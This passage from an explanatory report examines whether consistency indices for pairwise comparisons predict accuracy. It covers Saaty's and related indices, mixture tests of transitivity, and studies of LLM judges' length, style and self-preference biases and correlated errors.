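The same limit applies to the loop in the opposite direction. The adviser's sum is exactly 2, which a mixture of rankings can explain. A judge that produces the same loop every time has a sum of 3, which no mixture can explain. Choice rates of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 sum to 2.1, so no mixture can explain them either, even though the majority choices contain no loop.

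Regenwetter and colleagues applied this kind of test to 107 data sets that combined choices from many people. Only four violated the limits significantly at the 5 percent level, no more than chance would produce. They also cite a 1985 reanalysis by Iverson and Falmagne, which found that only one of the violations Tversky reported was statistically significant.

Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and Transitivity of Preferences*, reviewed six replications of Tversky's task and found that many people predictably had majority loops. But the adviser example shows that shifting preferences can produce such loops. The mixture test also has limits. Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, notes that it assumes the person draws at random from the mixture for every choice. A guesser can also pass easily, since coin flips give a sum of 1.5. Song and colleagues make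 the same point about language models, which passed more often at higher temperatures, probably because their choices moved closer to coin flips.

A single language model may also switch between several rankings. Chawla and colleagues fitted a statistical model that allowed each judge up to five Bradley-Terry rankings and drew each answer from one of them at random. In most cases, this model predicted choices on unseen pairs at least as well as a single ranking did. The gains were largest on moral dilemmas and isotope half-lives, and small or absent on jokes and city populations.

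Several rankings from one judge need not reflect several legitimate points of view. When DeepSeek-R1 14B compared the populations of 50 American cities, the model fitted to its answers included a main ranking that put Denver 41st and two others, with a combined weight of 41 percent, that put it third. Denver is the 19th largest city in the country. Population has a true order, so at least some of these rankings are wrong, even if each is coherent.

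Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that errors correlated across items could produce the same pattern, and that they have no independent evidence that the separate rankings exist inside the models. In simulations, their method recovered up to four rankings well but did worse with five, so its estimate of almost five for DeepSeek-R1 14B on the moral dilemmas is especially uncertain.

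## Do more consistent judges give more accurate and more stable rankings?

More consistent judges do give more accurate and more stable rankings on average, if their errors are random. But the link is too weak to grade one judge from one set of verdicts, and it can disappear when a judge's errors all lean the same way. Most of the evidence on accuracy comes from simulated comparison matrices, where the researcher knows the true weights. The evidence on language models comes mainly from a few small models used as judges.

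### How a mistake can improve the weights

In the first section, a judge's extra mistake improved the estimated weights. Grzybowski also works that example on Saaty's whole-number scale, where the arithmetic is easier to follow. The true weights are still 0.46, 0.25, 0.19 and 0.10. After rounding to the scale, the judge wrongly rates the first item at 3 times the second and the third at 4 times the fourth, when both ratios should be 2. It correctly rates the second and third items as equal, since their true ratio of 1.3 rounds to 1.

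The geometric mean method multiplies the entries in each item's row. The second item's row is 1/3, 1, 1 and 3, with a product of 1. The third item's row is 1/2, 1, 1 and 4, with a product of 2, so the third item wrongly ranks ahead of the second. If the judge makes another mistake and rates the second item at 2 times the third, the two products swap and the order is right. The average relative error of the weights falls from 19.2 to 10.2 percent, but both inconsistency indices rise, Saaty's CI from 0.017 to 0.058 and the worst-triad index K from 0.44 to 0.67.

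*The quality of priority ratios estimation* (Kazibudzki, 2016) gives an example in which the judge compares each pair in both directions. The true weights are 0.35, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.15. The first item is 1.4 times as good as the second, which rounds to 1, but the reverse ratio is 0.71, which rounds to 1/2. If the analyst keeps one answer per pair, the matrix is perfectly consistent but ranks the first three items equal. If the analyst keeps both, the answers are inconsistent, but the first item ranks first and the average error of the weights halves, from 0.036 to 0.018, because the reverse answers keep information that rounding removed from the consistent matrix.

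### Simulated judges with known weights

Grzybowski ran simulations to find out how common such cases are. When only one ratio was wrong and its error grew step by step, every index rose with the estimation error, so the rank correlation between them was 1 in every run.

The indices did much worse when several ratios were wrong. In the next simulation, the judge multiplied one ratio after another by the same factor, between 1.1 and 1.8, until every ratio was wrong. The table gives the average rank correlation between each index and the absolute error of the weights from Saaty's method.

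| Items | Number of wrong ratios | Saaty's index (CI) | GCI | Worst triad (K) | Average triad (ATI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.81 | 0.23 | 0.21 | −0.18 | 0.36 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.35 | −0.13 | 0.46 |
| 6 | 0.86 | 0.47 | 0.45 | −0.09 | 0.55 |
| 7 | 0.88 | 0.54 | 0.53 | −0.07 | 0.61 |

The design partly explains the low figures. Every mistake favours the item earlier in the list, much as an AI judge might favour the first response if nobody swapped the order. Once most of the ratios are wrong in the same direction, they become more consistent with one another again. This is easy to calculate for the geometric index GCI, which equals a third of the average (ln t)² over all triads. With four items, its expected value peaks when four of the six ratios are wrong, and it is lower with all six wrong than with three. The weights, however, become less accurate with each additional wrong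 ratio. If all six ratios are off by a factor of 1.8, the geometric mean method overstates the first item relative to the last by a factor of 2.4.

Real errors also differ in size, so Grzybowski simulated 240,000 four-item matrices with small errors throughout. In three quarters of them, one ratio was also off by a factor of 2 to 4. Grzybowski then sorted the matrices into 15 groups by Saaty's index. The table shows five of these groups, with the average absolute error of a weight when the weights add up to 1. The CR column uses an RI of 0.884.

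| CI | CR | Average error | Error that 10% of matrices exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.005 | below 0.01 | 0.018 | 0.035 |
| 0.027 to 0.039 | 0.03 to 0.04 | 0.035 | 0.062 |
| 0.072 to 0.083 | 0.08 to 0.09 | 0.042 | 0.076 |
| 0.105 to 0.117 | 0.12 to 0.13 | 0.041 | 0.072 |
| above 0.150 | above 0.17 | 0.039 | 0.063 |

The average error in the weights rose with CR up to a CR of about 0.08. Above that, it levelled off and then fell slightly, so matrices that far exceeded Saaty's limit were no worse than those that only just passed. With ATI, the average error kept rising from the lowest group to the highest.

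The result depends on how the analyst measures error, though. The rank correlation between Saaty's index and the groups' average error was 0.94 for relative errors and 0.54 for absolute errors. For relative errors, ATI was only slightly better, at 0.99. The indices also hardly differed when there were more than seven items.

Kazibudzki ran a similar simulation with 10,000 four-item matrices and looked at the error that only the best 5 percent of matrices in each group stayed below. Its rank correlation with the index was 0.34 for Saaty's index, 0.39 for GCI, 0.93 for K and 0.94 for ATI. An index that Kazibudzki designed for the purpose reached 0.996:

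average of (ln t)² / (1 + largest (ln t)²)

The numerator is three times GCI, so the improvement comes from the denominator, which limits the influence of a single very bad triad. This fits Garuti's point that the redundant comparisons offset much of the effect of one gross error.

These correlations use averages or percentiles of whole groups, which hide how much individual matrices vary. In the most consistent group under Kazibudzki's index, 5 percent of matrices had an error above 0.072, which is higher than the average error of 0.071 in the least consistent group. An index that sorts groups almost perfectly can therefore still badly mispredict the error in one judge's matrix.

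### Rankings that overrule the judge

An index may also predict how often the final ranking contradicts the judge's verdicts. Mazurek and Kułakowski (2020), in *Satisfaction of the Condition of Order Preservation*, started with consistent matrices of three to nine items and disturbed every ratio by a random factor of up to 4. They then checked whether the item the judge preferred in each pair also got the higher weight. It did in about 90 percent of comparisons when CI was below 0.10. When CI was higher, it did in 87 percent of comparisons with three items and 81 percent with nine. Violations grew roughly in line with both CI and K, and Saaty's weights and geometric mean weights performed almost equally well.

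This is weak evidence about accuracy because the test compares the ranking with the judge's verdicts rather than with the true order. When the verdicts form a loop, any ranking must contradict at least one of them, so the two measures are bound to be somewhat related.

### A test on people

Sato and Tan, in *Inconsistency Indices in Pairwise Comparisons*, tested CR on Japanese university students instead of simulated judges. In one survey, 370 students ranked four political issues directly and also compared them in pairs. The two rankings largely matched for 250 students, with a rank correlation of at least 0.7. The average CR was about 0.2 both for these students and for the other 120, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.64). If a high CR were a sign of an unreliable ranking, the 120 students whose rankings differed more should have had higher CRs.

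In the other survey, 371 students compared four features of a job, such as salary and location, and later said how well the resulting weights matched their preferences. The average CR was 0.207 among students who called the weights true and 0.209 among those who called them false. Sato and Tan's p-value of 0.49 is weak evidence because their test seems to have compared the heights of the bars in their histograms instead of the students' CRs. The test used 110 numbers, not 371, and found exactly the same variation between groups for two different indices.

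The second index, which they devised themselves, adds the imaginary parts of the matrix's eigenvalues, which Saaty's index ignores because they cancel out. In the first survey it clearly separated the students whose rankings matched, who averaged 0.24, from the others, who averaged 0.39. In the second survey its average rose steadily from 0.20 for "true" to 0.58 for "false", but the significance of this rise is uncertain because it was assessed with the same doubtful test. CR's poor performance may therefore be a weakness of CR and not of consistency measures in general. Neither survey could measure accuracy, because only the student knows the correct order of their preferences.

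### Eight language models and human ratings

*Who can we trust?* comes closest to a direct test with AI judges. Eight open-weight models with three to nine billion parameters judged SummEval, a dataset of 100 news articles with 16 machine-written summaries each and human scores for every summary. Each model compared all pairs of summaries in both orders. The paper then fitted a Bradley-Terry model with an extra parameter, σ, for each judge k:

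P(judge k prefers i to j) = 1/(1 + exp(−(s_i − s_j)/σ_k))

All judges share the same item strengths, s. A judge with a small σ responds sharply to differences in strength, while one with a large σ gives probabilities close to 0.5. 1/σ estimates a judge's reliability, and fitting it requires no human scores or other reference verdicts.

| Correlation of 1/σ with | SummEval | Topical-Chat |
|---|---|---|
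| One minus the cycle rate | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Agreement with human rankings | 0.72 | 0.67 |

The paper does not report the correlation an overseer would most like to know, which is between the cycle rate and agreement with humans. The two known correlations imply that, for these eight judges, the correlation between one minus the cycle rate and agreement with humans must lie between 0.35 and 0.95 on SummEval, and between 0.36 and 0.90 on Topical-Chat. Judges with fewer cycles therefore tended to agree more with humans, but the link could be modest or very strong.

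Eight judges are also too few to conclude much about other judges. By the usual approximation, the 95 percent confidence interval for the 0.72 runs from about 0.04 to 0.95, and the one for the 0.67 includes zero.

One judge may account for much of the 0.72. On SummEval, Llama-3.2-3B's rankings had a correlation of only 0.18 with the human rankings, compared with 0.26 to 0.47 for the other seven judges, which puts it three standard deviations below their average. If it is equally extreme on 1/σ, it would produce a correlation of 0.53 even if the other seven showed no relationship. The rank correlation, which is less sensitive to outliers, is more encouraging. It is 0.86 for all eight judges and, if Llama-3.2-3B comes last on both measures, still 0.79 for the other seven.

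How much of the link comes from consistency is also unclear. The paper describes σ as a measure of internal consistency, not of agreement with the majority. But because all judges share one set of strengths, a judge with a perfectly consistent but different order would also get a large σ. Some of the correlation with human rankings may therefore come from agreement among the judges, which a cycle rate does not measure.

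Comparing tasks gives the opposite result from comparing judges. The models were generally less consistent on Topical-Chat than on SummEval, yet their combined rankings agreed more with humans on Topical-Chat. Agreement was highest for engagingness, which the paper describes as especially inconsistent. A higher cycle rate on a new task is therefore poor evidence that the judge is less accurate on that task. These results don't show that cycles improve accuracy, because the two datasets differ in many other ways, including the number of responses per prompt.

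Weighting the judges by 1/σ improved their combined ranking only slightly. Its correlation with human rankings rose from 0.494 to 0.505 on SummEval and from 0.585 to 0.599 on Topical-Chat. Gemma-2-9B, the best single judge, reached 0.504 on SummEval and 0.637 on Topical-Chat, but an overseer would need human scores to know which judge was best.

### Larger and newer judges

Among the four judges that Wang and colleagues tested, those with fewer contradictions were also more accurate. From best to worst on both measures, they were Llama-3.1-70B, GPT-4o, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-3B. But ties counted against a judge on both measures, so declaring fewer ties would have improved both scores.

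*Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) reviews earlier work in which more capable judges were not always more consistent. It also cites SAGE, a 2025 benchmark that tests judges without human labels, on which even top models failed in roughly a quarter of difficult cases. The paper's own analysis finds that most inconsistency comes from pairs that are close in rank. A well-calibrated judge is often inconsistent on such pairs, because its probabilities for them should be near 0.5.

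### Noisy verdicts can give accurate rankings

A ranking can be much more accurate than the individual verdicts behind it, because each item's position depends on many comparisons. Suppose a judge gets 20 percent of pairs wrong at random and the overseer ranks thirty items by their number of wins. About 89 percent of pairs are then in the right order. With a hundred items, the figure rises to about 93 percent, even though the coefficient of consistency ζ falls slightly, from 0.42 to 0.38, because it also depends on the number of items.

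Pokharel and colleagues simulated the relationship between ζ and ranking accuracy for the equally spaced Bradley-Terry model. They adjusted the noise to reach a chosen ζ and generated 100 tournaments for each setting, with 20, 50 or 100 items. Rankings were more accurate at higher ζ for every number of items, and above a ζ of about 0.8 the number of items made little difference. With 50 items, three methods of turning verdicts into a ranking gave almost the same results.

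In this model, ζ is almost certain to predict accuracy, because a single parameter controls both the number of loops and the number of mistakes. A real judge can also make mistakes that create no loops. The simulation shows how an overseer could estimate accuracy from ζ if the model were right, but it doesn't test whether language models behave this way.

### Stability from run to run

Even without reference verdicts, an overseer can run the same judge twice and compare the rankings. Pokharel and colleagues measure this run-to-run stability with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings score 1, and unrelated rankings score about 0. In principle, stability and consistency can occur in any combination:

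| | Similar rankings in every run | Different rankings in every run |
|---|---|---|
| Few loops | A clear order and enough comparisons | A new random order in each run |
| Many loops | The same loops in each run | Random noise |

In the simulations, consistency and stability usually rose together, but stability also depended on the amount of data. At a ζ of 0.5, τ was about 0.55 with 20 items and 0.79 with 100. In the simulation of incomplete tournaments described earlier, stability rose from about 0.55 with 20 percent of pairs to 1 with all of them, although ζ stayed the same. The value of 1 is expected, because both runs drew their pairs from the same set of verdicts and therefore used identical data when all pairs were included.

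In simulations by Pokharel and colleagues, larger tournaments with the same ζ gave more accurate and more stable rankings. Their conclusion that no amount of extra data will fix the inconsistency if ζ is low therefore applies only to the loops themselves, since extra data can still improve the ranking.

### Three judges on four real tasks

For the housing and emergency tasks, Pokharel and colleagues used Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and an eight-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 as judges. Each run used a random 40 percent of all pairs. The table gives the average ζ of two runs and the τ between their rankings for three of the four tasks.

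| Task | ζ: Llama | ζ: DeepSeek | ζ: Qwen | τ: Llama | τ: DeepSeek | τ: Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homeless youth | 0.917 | 0.851 | 0.839 | 0.923 | 0.887 | 0.925 |
| Homeless families | 0.867 | 0.815 | 0.793 | 0.880 | 0.885 | 0.930 |
| Emergency patients | 0.900 | 0.839 | 0.819 | 0.895 | 0.896 | 0.897 |

On all three tasks in the table, Llama had the highest ζ, while Qwen was the most stable and the least consistent. Llama also had the highest ζ and Qwen the highest stability for single homeless adults. An overseer would have chosen Llama by looking only at loops, but Qwen by looking only at stability.

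Llama's lead in ζ is large, but Qwen's lead in stability is often tiny. For homeless youth, the difference between Qwen and Llama is about 100 of the 157,080 pairs. For emergency patients, all three models are within 0.003 of one another. Each figure comes from a single pair of runs, so small differences could easily be due to chance. Only the result for families shows a clear gap between Qwen and both other models. Still, if all three models were equally stable, the same one would come first on all four tasks only one time in 27.

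The set-up makes it harder to attribute either result to the judges alone. The two runs used different samples of pairs, so τ reflects the choice of pairs as well as the judge's variability. Another copy of Qwen2.5-7B read each judge's written answer and extracted the verdict. For the homelessness tasks, it was told to identify which household the text had selected for transitional housing, although the judges had been asked which household was more vulnerable. Any errors in this step would count against the judge's consistency.

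Unlike ζ, stability is hard to estimate from a small pilot. With thirty cases, the estimates were usually too low because each case was in far fewer comparisons than in the full set. An overseer therefore has to test stability with about as many comparisons per item as the real pipeline will use.

Every patient in the data had an urgency level from triage nurses, and every household had a vulnerability score that services used to set priorities. Both could have served as reference verdicts, but the researchers used them only to choose representative samples, not to check the models' rankings. We therefore don't know whether Llama's fewer loops or Qwen's steadier rankings went with better decisions.

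## Can a judge be fully consistent and still wrong?

Yes. A judge is fully consistent when all its verdicts fit a single order, and that order can be the wrong one.

### Reversing and relabelling

Take any set of verdicts and reverse them all, so that every loser becomes the winner. If the original judge was right on 90 percent of pairs, the reversed judge is right on 10 percent. Yet the main indices give both judges the same score:

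- The coefficient ζ depends only on the number of loops. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the reversed verdicts form a loop in the other direction. A triple without a loop fits the opposite order after the reversal, so it still has no loop.
- Saaty's index depends on λmax, the largest eigenvalue of the comparison matrix. Reversing the judgments turns each ratio a_ij into 1/a_ij, which equals a_ji. The new matrix is therefore the old one with rows and columns swapped, and this swap leaves the eigenvalues unchanged.
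- The geometric index, GCI, adds up the squares of ln(a_ij × w_j/w_i). After the reversal, each weight becomes its reciprocal, so each logarithm changes sign but its square stays the same.
- Koczkodaj's index, K, uses the smaller of |1 − t| and |1 − 1/t| for each triple. The reversal turns t into 1/t, so the two values only trade places.

For example, the judge who answered 5, 5 and 2 in the second section had t = 0.08. The reversed answers are 1/5, 1/5 and 1/2, which give t = 12.5, or 1/0.08. Saaty's index is 0.376 and K is 0.92 in both cases.

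Shuffling the names of the items doesn't change an index either, because the calculation treats all items alike. Five items have 120 possible orders, and a judge that follows any one of them has a ζ of 1. Only one of these orders is right on all ten pairs, and only 14 are right on at least eight. The average accuracy over all 120 orders is 50 percent, the same as guessing.

An index therefore can't show which order is right without an assumption that connects the verdicts to quality. The accuracy formula in the fourth section relied on one such assumption, that the verdicts are scattered around the true order.

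### A judge that always picks the longer answer

Suppose a judge compares five answers by counting words:

| Answer | True rank | Words | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 180 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 420 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 250 | 1 |
| D | 4 | 600 | 4 |
| E | 5 | 310 | 2 |

The verdicts cannot form a loop, because if D is longer than B and B is longer than E, then D is longer than E. So ζ is 1, but the judge is right on only three of the ten pairs and ranks the best answer last.

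The judge's accuracy is simply the share of pairs in which the longer answer is also the better one. If length and quality are jointly normal with correlation ρ, this share is

1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

That gives 50 percent for a correlation of 0, 60 percent for 0.3, 67 percent for 0.5 and 40 percent for −0.3. The cycle rate is zero in every case, so the accuracy formula would give 100 percent.

The correlation between length and correctness can depend on how a benchmark's designers chose the pairs. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models whose designers tried to control for length. They overcorrected, so the shorter response is correct on 59.7 percent of pairs. A judge that always picks the longer response would be right on about 40 percent.

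Real judges can behave much like this. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) studied models that compare two answers about an image and tend to favour the more informative one. In the original data, the more informative answer was wrong in 32 percent of pairs, and the judges were right more than 65 percent of the time. When the researchers raised that share to 50 percent, the judges' accuracy fell to slightly above chance. A judge that always picked the more informative answer would have scored 68 percent on the original data and 50 percent on the altered data.

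### Consistent and error-free matrices

*Pairwise comparison matrices and the error-free property of the decision maker* (Temesi, 2011) makes the same distinction for ratio judgments. A matrix is error-free if its ratios match the decision-maker's real preferences. An error-free matrix is always consistent, but a consistent one can contain errors. Temesi therefore recommends asking the decision-maker further questions even after the matrix is consistent or nearly so.

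An example in Temesi (2006), in *Consistency of the decision-maker in pair-wise comparisons*, shows why. A decision-maker rates the first item at 2 times the second, the second at 9 times the third, and the first at 7 times the third. The first two answers imply 18 rather than 7. Temesi considers three ways to resolve this:

| First to second | Second to third | First to third |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.5 | 7 |
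| 1 | 9 | 9 |
| 1.5 | 6 | 9 |

All three versions are perfectly consistent, but they differ on whether the first item is better than the second and by how much. Only the decision-maker can say which one is right, if any is.

Rounding alone can also produce a consistent matrix with errors. In Grzybowski's second example, four items have true weights of 0.35, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.15. The judge knows the true ratios but has to round them to whole numbers on Saaty's scale. The ratio of the first item to the second, 1.17, becomes 1, and so does the ratio of the third to the fourth, 1.33. The other four ratios range from 1.5 to 2.33 and become 2.

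The resulting matrix is perfectly consistent, so every index is zero and every weighting method gives the same weights of 1/3, 1/3, 1/6 and 1/6. These weights are off by 10.9 percent on average, and they tie the first item with the second and the third with the fourth.

The ratio of the second item to the third is exactly 1.5, so the judge could just as well have rounded it down to 1. The matrix would then be inconsistent, but the geometric mean method would rank all four items correctly, with an average error of only 5.5 percent.

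### Which biases leave no loops

A preference for length is one example of a bias that attaches to the items. Suppose a judge multiplies the true weight of each item i by its own bias factor b_i, so that every true ratio is multiplied by b_i/b_j. For three items, the effect on t = a13/(a12 × a23) is

(b1/b3) / ((b1/b2) × (b2/b3)) = 1

The bias cancels out, so K, GCI and the average triad index don't change. Saaty's index doesn't change either, because the old weights multiplied by the same factors solve the new equations with the same λmax. For example, if three items have weights of 4, 2 and 1, the ratios are 2 for first to second, 2 for second to third and 4 for first to third. A judge who overrates the third item by a factor of 8 gives 2, 1/4 and 1/2 instead. These ratios are still consistent, but the worst item now ranks first.

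When a judge only names winners, such a bias can even make it look more consistent. Take three responses with Bradley-Terry worths of 4, 2 and 1. An unbiased judge produces a loop 18 percent of the time and picks the better response in 71 percent of comparisons. If the weaker responses are longer and the judge favours length, the worths might become 4, 20 and 100. The judge then produces a loop only 5 percent of the time, but it picks the better response in just 12 percent of comparisons.

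A bias can create loops if its effect depends on the opponent, as when a judge considers length only if two answers seem about equally good. A bias that changes from one prompt to the next does not create loops, because all the answers compared in a tournament respond to the same prompt.

### Length and style

In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tested judges for length and style bias on pairs that should have been ties. For length, the judges compared 50 answers with versions padded to about 2.8 times the length without new facts. For style, they compared a markdown version, with headings and bullet points, with a plain prose version of the same content. The scores range from −1 to +1 and show how much more often each judge picked the longer or markdown version than the other.

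| Judge | Longer version | Markdown version |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |

Judges may prefer markdown because it is easier to read, so Soumik asked two people to compare 30 of the style pairs. They preferred markdown 57 percent of the time, while every judge except GPT-4o preferred it on 73 to 97 percent of the same pairs. The gap is large, although only two people took part.

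The bias toward markdown varied by topic, and no judge chose the longer version every time. Variation by topic would not create loops among answers to the same prompt, since each prompt has one topic. But Soumik's test included only two versions of each answer, so it can't show whether a judge would rank a short, a medium and a long version in a consistent order.

Length bias also varies by language. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for judges, includes pairs that human annotators called a tie but for which the judge named a winner. The judge picked the longer response in 68.7 percent of these pairs, ranging from 53.6 percent in Yoruba to 79.4 percent in Spanish. An overseer who measured length bias only in Yoruba would greatly underestimate it in Spanish, and the cycle rate could be the same in both languages.

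Other evidence suggests that length bias has almost disappeared. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, including several from early 2026. For every judge, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011.

They warn against generalising from this result because they used only one prompt template and one measure of length bias. The figure is also suspiciously low. The judges agreed with 79 to 85 percent of the human votes that named a winner, and Chen and colleagues reproduced 67.4 percent of MT-Bench's human votes from surface features alone. If length is one of those features, even an unbiased judge's verdicts should correlate with length.

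### Self-preference

A judge that rates its own answers highly may be biased, or its answers may be better. *Play Favorites* (2025) warns that comparing a judge's scores for its own and other models' answers can't show which is true without a measure of quality, such as human scores. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) addresses this problem by comparing the judge's scores for its own answers with trusted "gold" judgments of the same answers.

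Some judges favour their own answers, and others mark them down. On the ArenaHard benchmark, *UDA* (2025) found that judges rated their own answers anywhere from 38 percent lower to 90 percent higher than other judges did. This comparison depends on how good the other judges are. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found some self-preference in every image-and-text model it tested, and found that Qwen models tended to favour one another.

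Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed clues of writing style by having ten models judge sets of story constraints that models had chosen from a shared pool. Self-preference disappeared when the judges didn't know which model had made each selection. When a label named the source, the judges raised scores for selections labelled as their own and lowered scores for the rest, whether or not the label was true. Choosing story constraints is very different from answering questions, but the result suggests that much of the measured self-preference comes from style, quality or labels.

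On a leaderboard, a judge's own model is usually one competitor among many. If the judge favours that model equally against every opponent, the model rises in the ranking without creating loops in the judge's preferences. In training, all the candidate responses often come from the same model, so an equal bonus for each of them cancels out.

### Missing what matters

A judge can also be consistent because its judgments don't respond to a relevant difference. Chen and colleagues had seven judges assess whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. They then edited the claims. Some edits changed only the format, tone or order of clauses, while others made the claim broader or more certain, for example by extending a result from one river basin to all basins or by removing a hedge. Three human annotators checked which edits changed what was claimed.

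The judges kept their verdict after 94.5 percent of the harmless edits but changed it after only 31.9 percent of the edits that mattered. Removing a hedge changed 21 percent of verdicts. The judges assessed claims one at a time, so the study had no loops to count. But if a pairwise judge ignored overconfidence and ranked answers by their other qualities, ignoring it would not create loops.

### Errors that judges share

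Adding more judges helps less than it seems to if they make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine judges from seven model families 1,000 pairs from RewardBench. The average correlation between two judges' errors, φ, was 0.44. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent judges that would carry as much information:

k/(1 + (k − 1)φ) = 9/(1 + 8 × 0.44) = 1.99

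With this correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only 2.3 independent ones. The majority was right on 92.7 percent of pairs, compared with a predicted 99.5 percent for independent judges and 95.5 percent for the best single judge.

Unanimous verdicts can also be wrong. In another of Kohli's tests, the judges decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. All nine agreed on 319 of 1,000 items, but 9.1 percent of those answers differed from the majority answer of 100 human annotators. Nine independent judges would almost never all agree on a wrong answer.

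*SynthAVE* (2026) applied Kohli's formula to 21 judge configurations that checked product data and found about 2.6 effective votes. The judges' errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so mixing families helped somewhat. In Kohli's sentence test, the difference between within-family and cross-family correlations was much smaller, and the three most similar pairs each combined judges from different companies.

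Shared errors can make a panel look more consistent. The Condorcet loops in the fifth section arose because the judges disagreed, but nine judges that all rank answers by length produce majority verdicts without loops. An overseer needs reference verdicts to calculate φ, because without them the overseer can't tell shared errors from shared correct verdicts.

The method in *Who can we trust?* weights judges without human scores and has the same limitation. Qian and co-authors acknowledge that without ground truth, nobody can distinguish a consistent but biased majority, such as one that prefers longer responses, from a correct minority. This follows from the relabelling argument, because if most judges rank by length and a few by quality, nobody can tell from the verdicts alone which group is which.

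Repeating the question averages out a judge's randomness but not its systematic bias, as Padolsey points out in *LLM Judges Are Unreliable*. Suppose a judge picks the longer answer 70 percent of the time, and length has nothing to do with quality. Its cycle rate is 21 percent and its accuracy is 50 percent. If the overseer asks nine times and takes the majority verdict, that verdict is the longer answer 90 percent of the time. The cycle rate falls to 9 percent, but accuracy remains 50 percent.

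A judge with high agreement between runs can have a similar problem. Qwen 3 8B had the highest agreement, 0.992, among the judges that Norman and colleagues tested for run-to-run consistency, despite a strong position bias. It ranked third from last among all 21 judges on JudgeBench, which has objectively correct answers.

### Is incoherence still a useful warning?

An overseer could accept all this and still use an index as a warning, since loops reveal mistakes whenever a true order exists. How useful the warning is depends on the type of error:

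| Error | Loops it creates |
|---|---|
| One mistake between the first and last of ten items | 8, if all other verdicts are right |
| One mistake between neighbours in an otherwise correct order | None |
| Criteria that change with the opponent | Sometimes many |
| One response overrated against every opponent in an otherwise correct order | None |
| All responses ranked by the wrong property | None |

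The geometric consistency index (GCI) helps explain why a high inconsistency score can warn of random errors but not of bias. GCI measures only the errors that the fitted weights can't explain. With ten items, if the errors are independent and equally large on average, about a fifth of their total squared size goes into the weights and GCI measures the rest. A high GCI is then a sign that the weights are probably inaccurate too. But a bias that consistently favors or disfavors particular items goes entirely into the weights, where GCI can't detect it.

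A high cycle rate is therefore a reason to investigate, but a low one is much weaker evidence that a judge is good. Suppose one judge ranks by true quality and another by length, and each departs from its own ranking on a random 10 percent of pairs. Both have an expected cycle rate of 9 percent, so measuring it does not help an overseer tell them apart.

Choosing the judge with fewer cycles can mean choosing the less accurate one. A judge that gets a random 20 percent of pairs wrong has an expected cycle rate of 16 percent. A judge that always picks the longer answer has a cycle rate of zero, even if it is right only half the time.

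## Does making human comparisons consistent improve them?

Making a judge's answers more consistent improves them if the inconsistency comes from random error. Simulations built on that assumption show a benefit, but experiments with people have found little or none. In one experiment, automatic correction made the answers less accurate.

Analysts who find a judge too inconsistent usually exclude the judge, change the numbers with an algorithm, or ask the judge to reconsider. Reconsidering can add information, because the judge may notice a slip or think harder about a close comparison. An algorithm can only adjust the existing answers, and excluding the judge discards them.

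### The fewest changes that pass the test

*On reducing inconsistency of pairwise comparison matrices below an acceptance threshold* (Bozóki, Fülöp and Poesz, 2013) shows how to find the smallest number of answers an analyst must change to bring CR down to 0.1. The three-item loop from the second section can illustrate the method. In that loop, A is twice as good as B, B is twice as good as C, and C is twice as good as A, which gives a CR of 0.48.

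1. Compare the direct ratio of A to C with the ratio that the other answers imply. Here t = 0.5/(2 × 2) = 0.125. CR is at most 0.1 only if t is between 0.38 and 2.63.
2. Keep two answers and solve for the remaining one. The ratio of A to C would have to rise from 0.5 to at least 1.52. Alternatively, the ratio of A to B, or of B to C, would have to fall from 2 to 0.66 or less.
3. Count the changes. One is enough, so the minimum is one. If no single change had worked, the search would move on to pairs of answers.
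4. List every repair of that size.

On Saaty's scale, the nearest permitted values give these repairs, each with a CR of 0.05:

| Answer changed | Old value | New value | Resulting order |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to C | 1/2 | 2 | A, B, C |
| A to B | 2 | 1/2 | B, C, A |
| B to C | 2 | 1/2 | C, A, B |

The repairs are equally small, but each puts a different item first. Nothing in the judge's answers favours one over another.

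For larger matrices, the method gives each answer a variable that is 1 if the answer changes and 0 if it doesn't, and a solver minimises the sum of these variables. The method uses the logarithms of the ratios because λmax is a convex function of them, which makes the search much easier. After finding a solution, the solver excludes it and searches again until there is no other repair that changes as few answers.

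With more items, the redundant answers can sometimes identify the mistake. Bozóki and colleagues put mistakes into Saaty's comparison of six cities by their distance from Philadelphia:

| Mistake | CR | Single answers that could repair it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.073 | No repair needed |
| Cairo to Tokyo entered as 3 instead of 1/3 | 0.081 | No repair needed |
| Cairo to Chicago entered as 1/8 instead of 8 | 0.580 | 1, the wrong one |
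| Cairo to Chicago entered as 2 instead of 8 | 0.108 | 6 of 15, including the wrong one |

The method finds the worst mistake exactly. But the Tokyo mistake, which is off by a factor of 9, goes unnoticed, while the matrix with the Chicago mistake, which is off by only a factor of 4, fails the consistency check.

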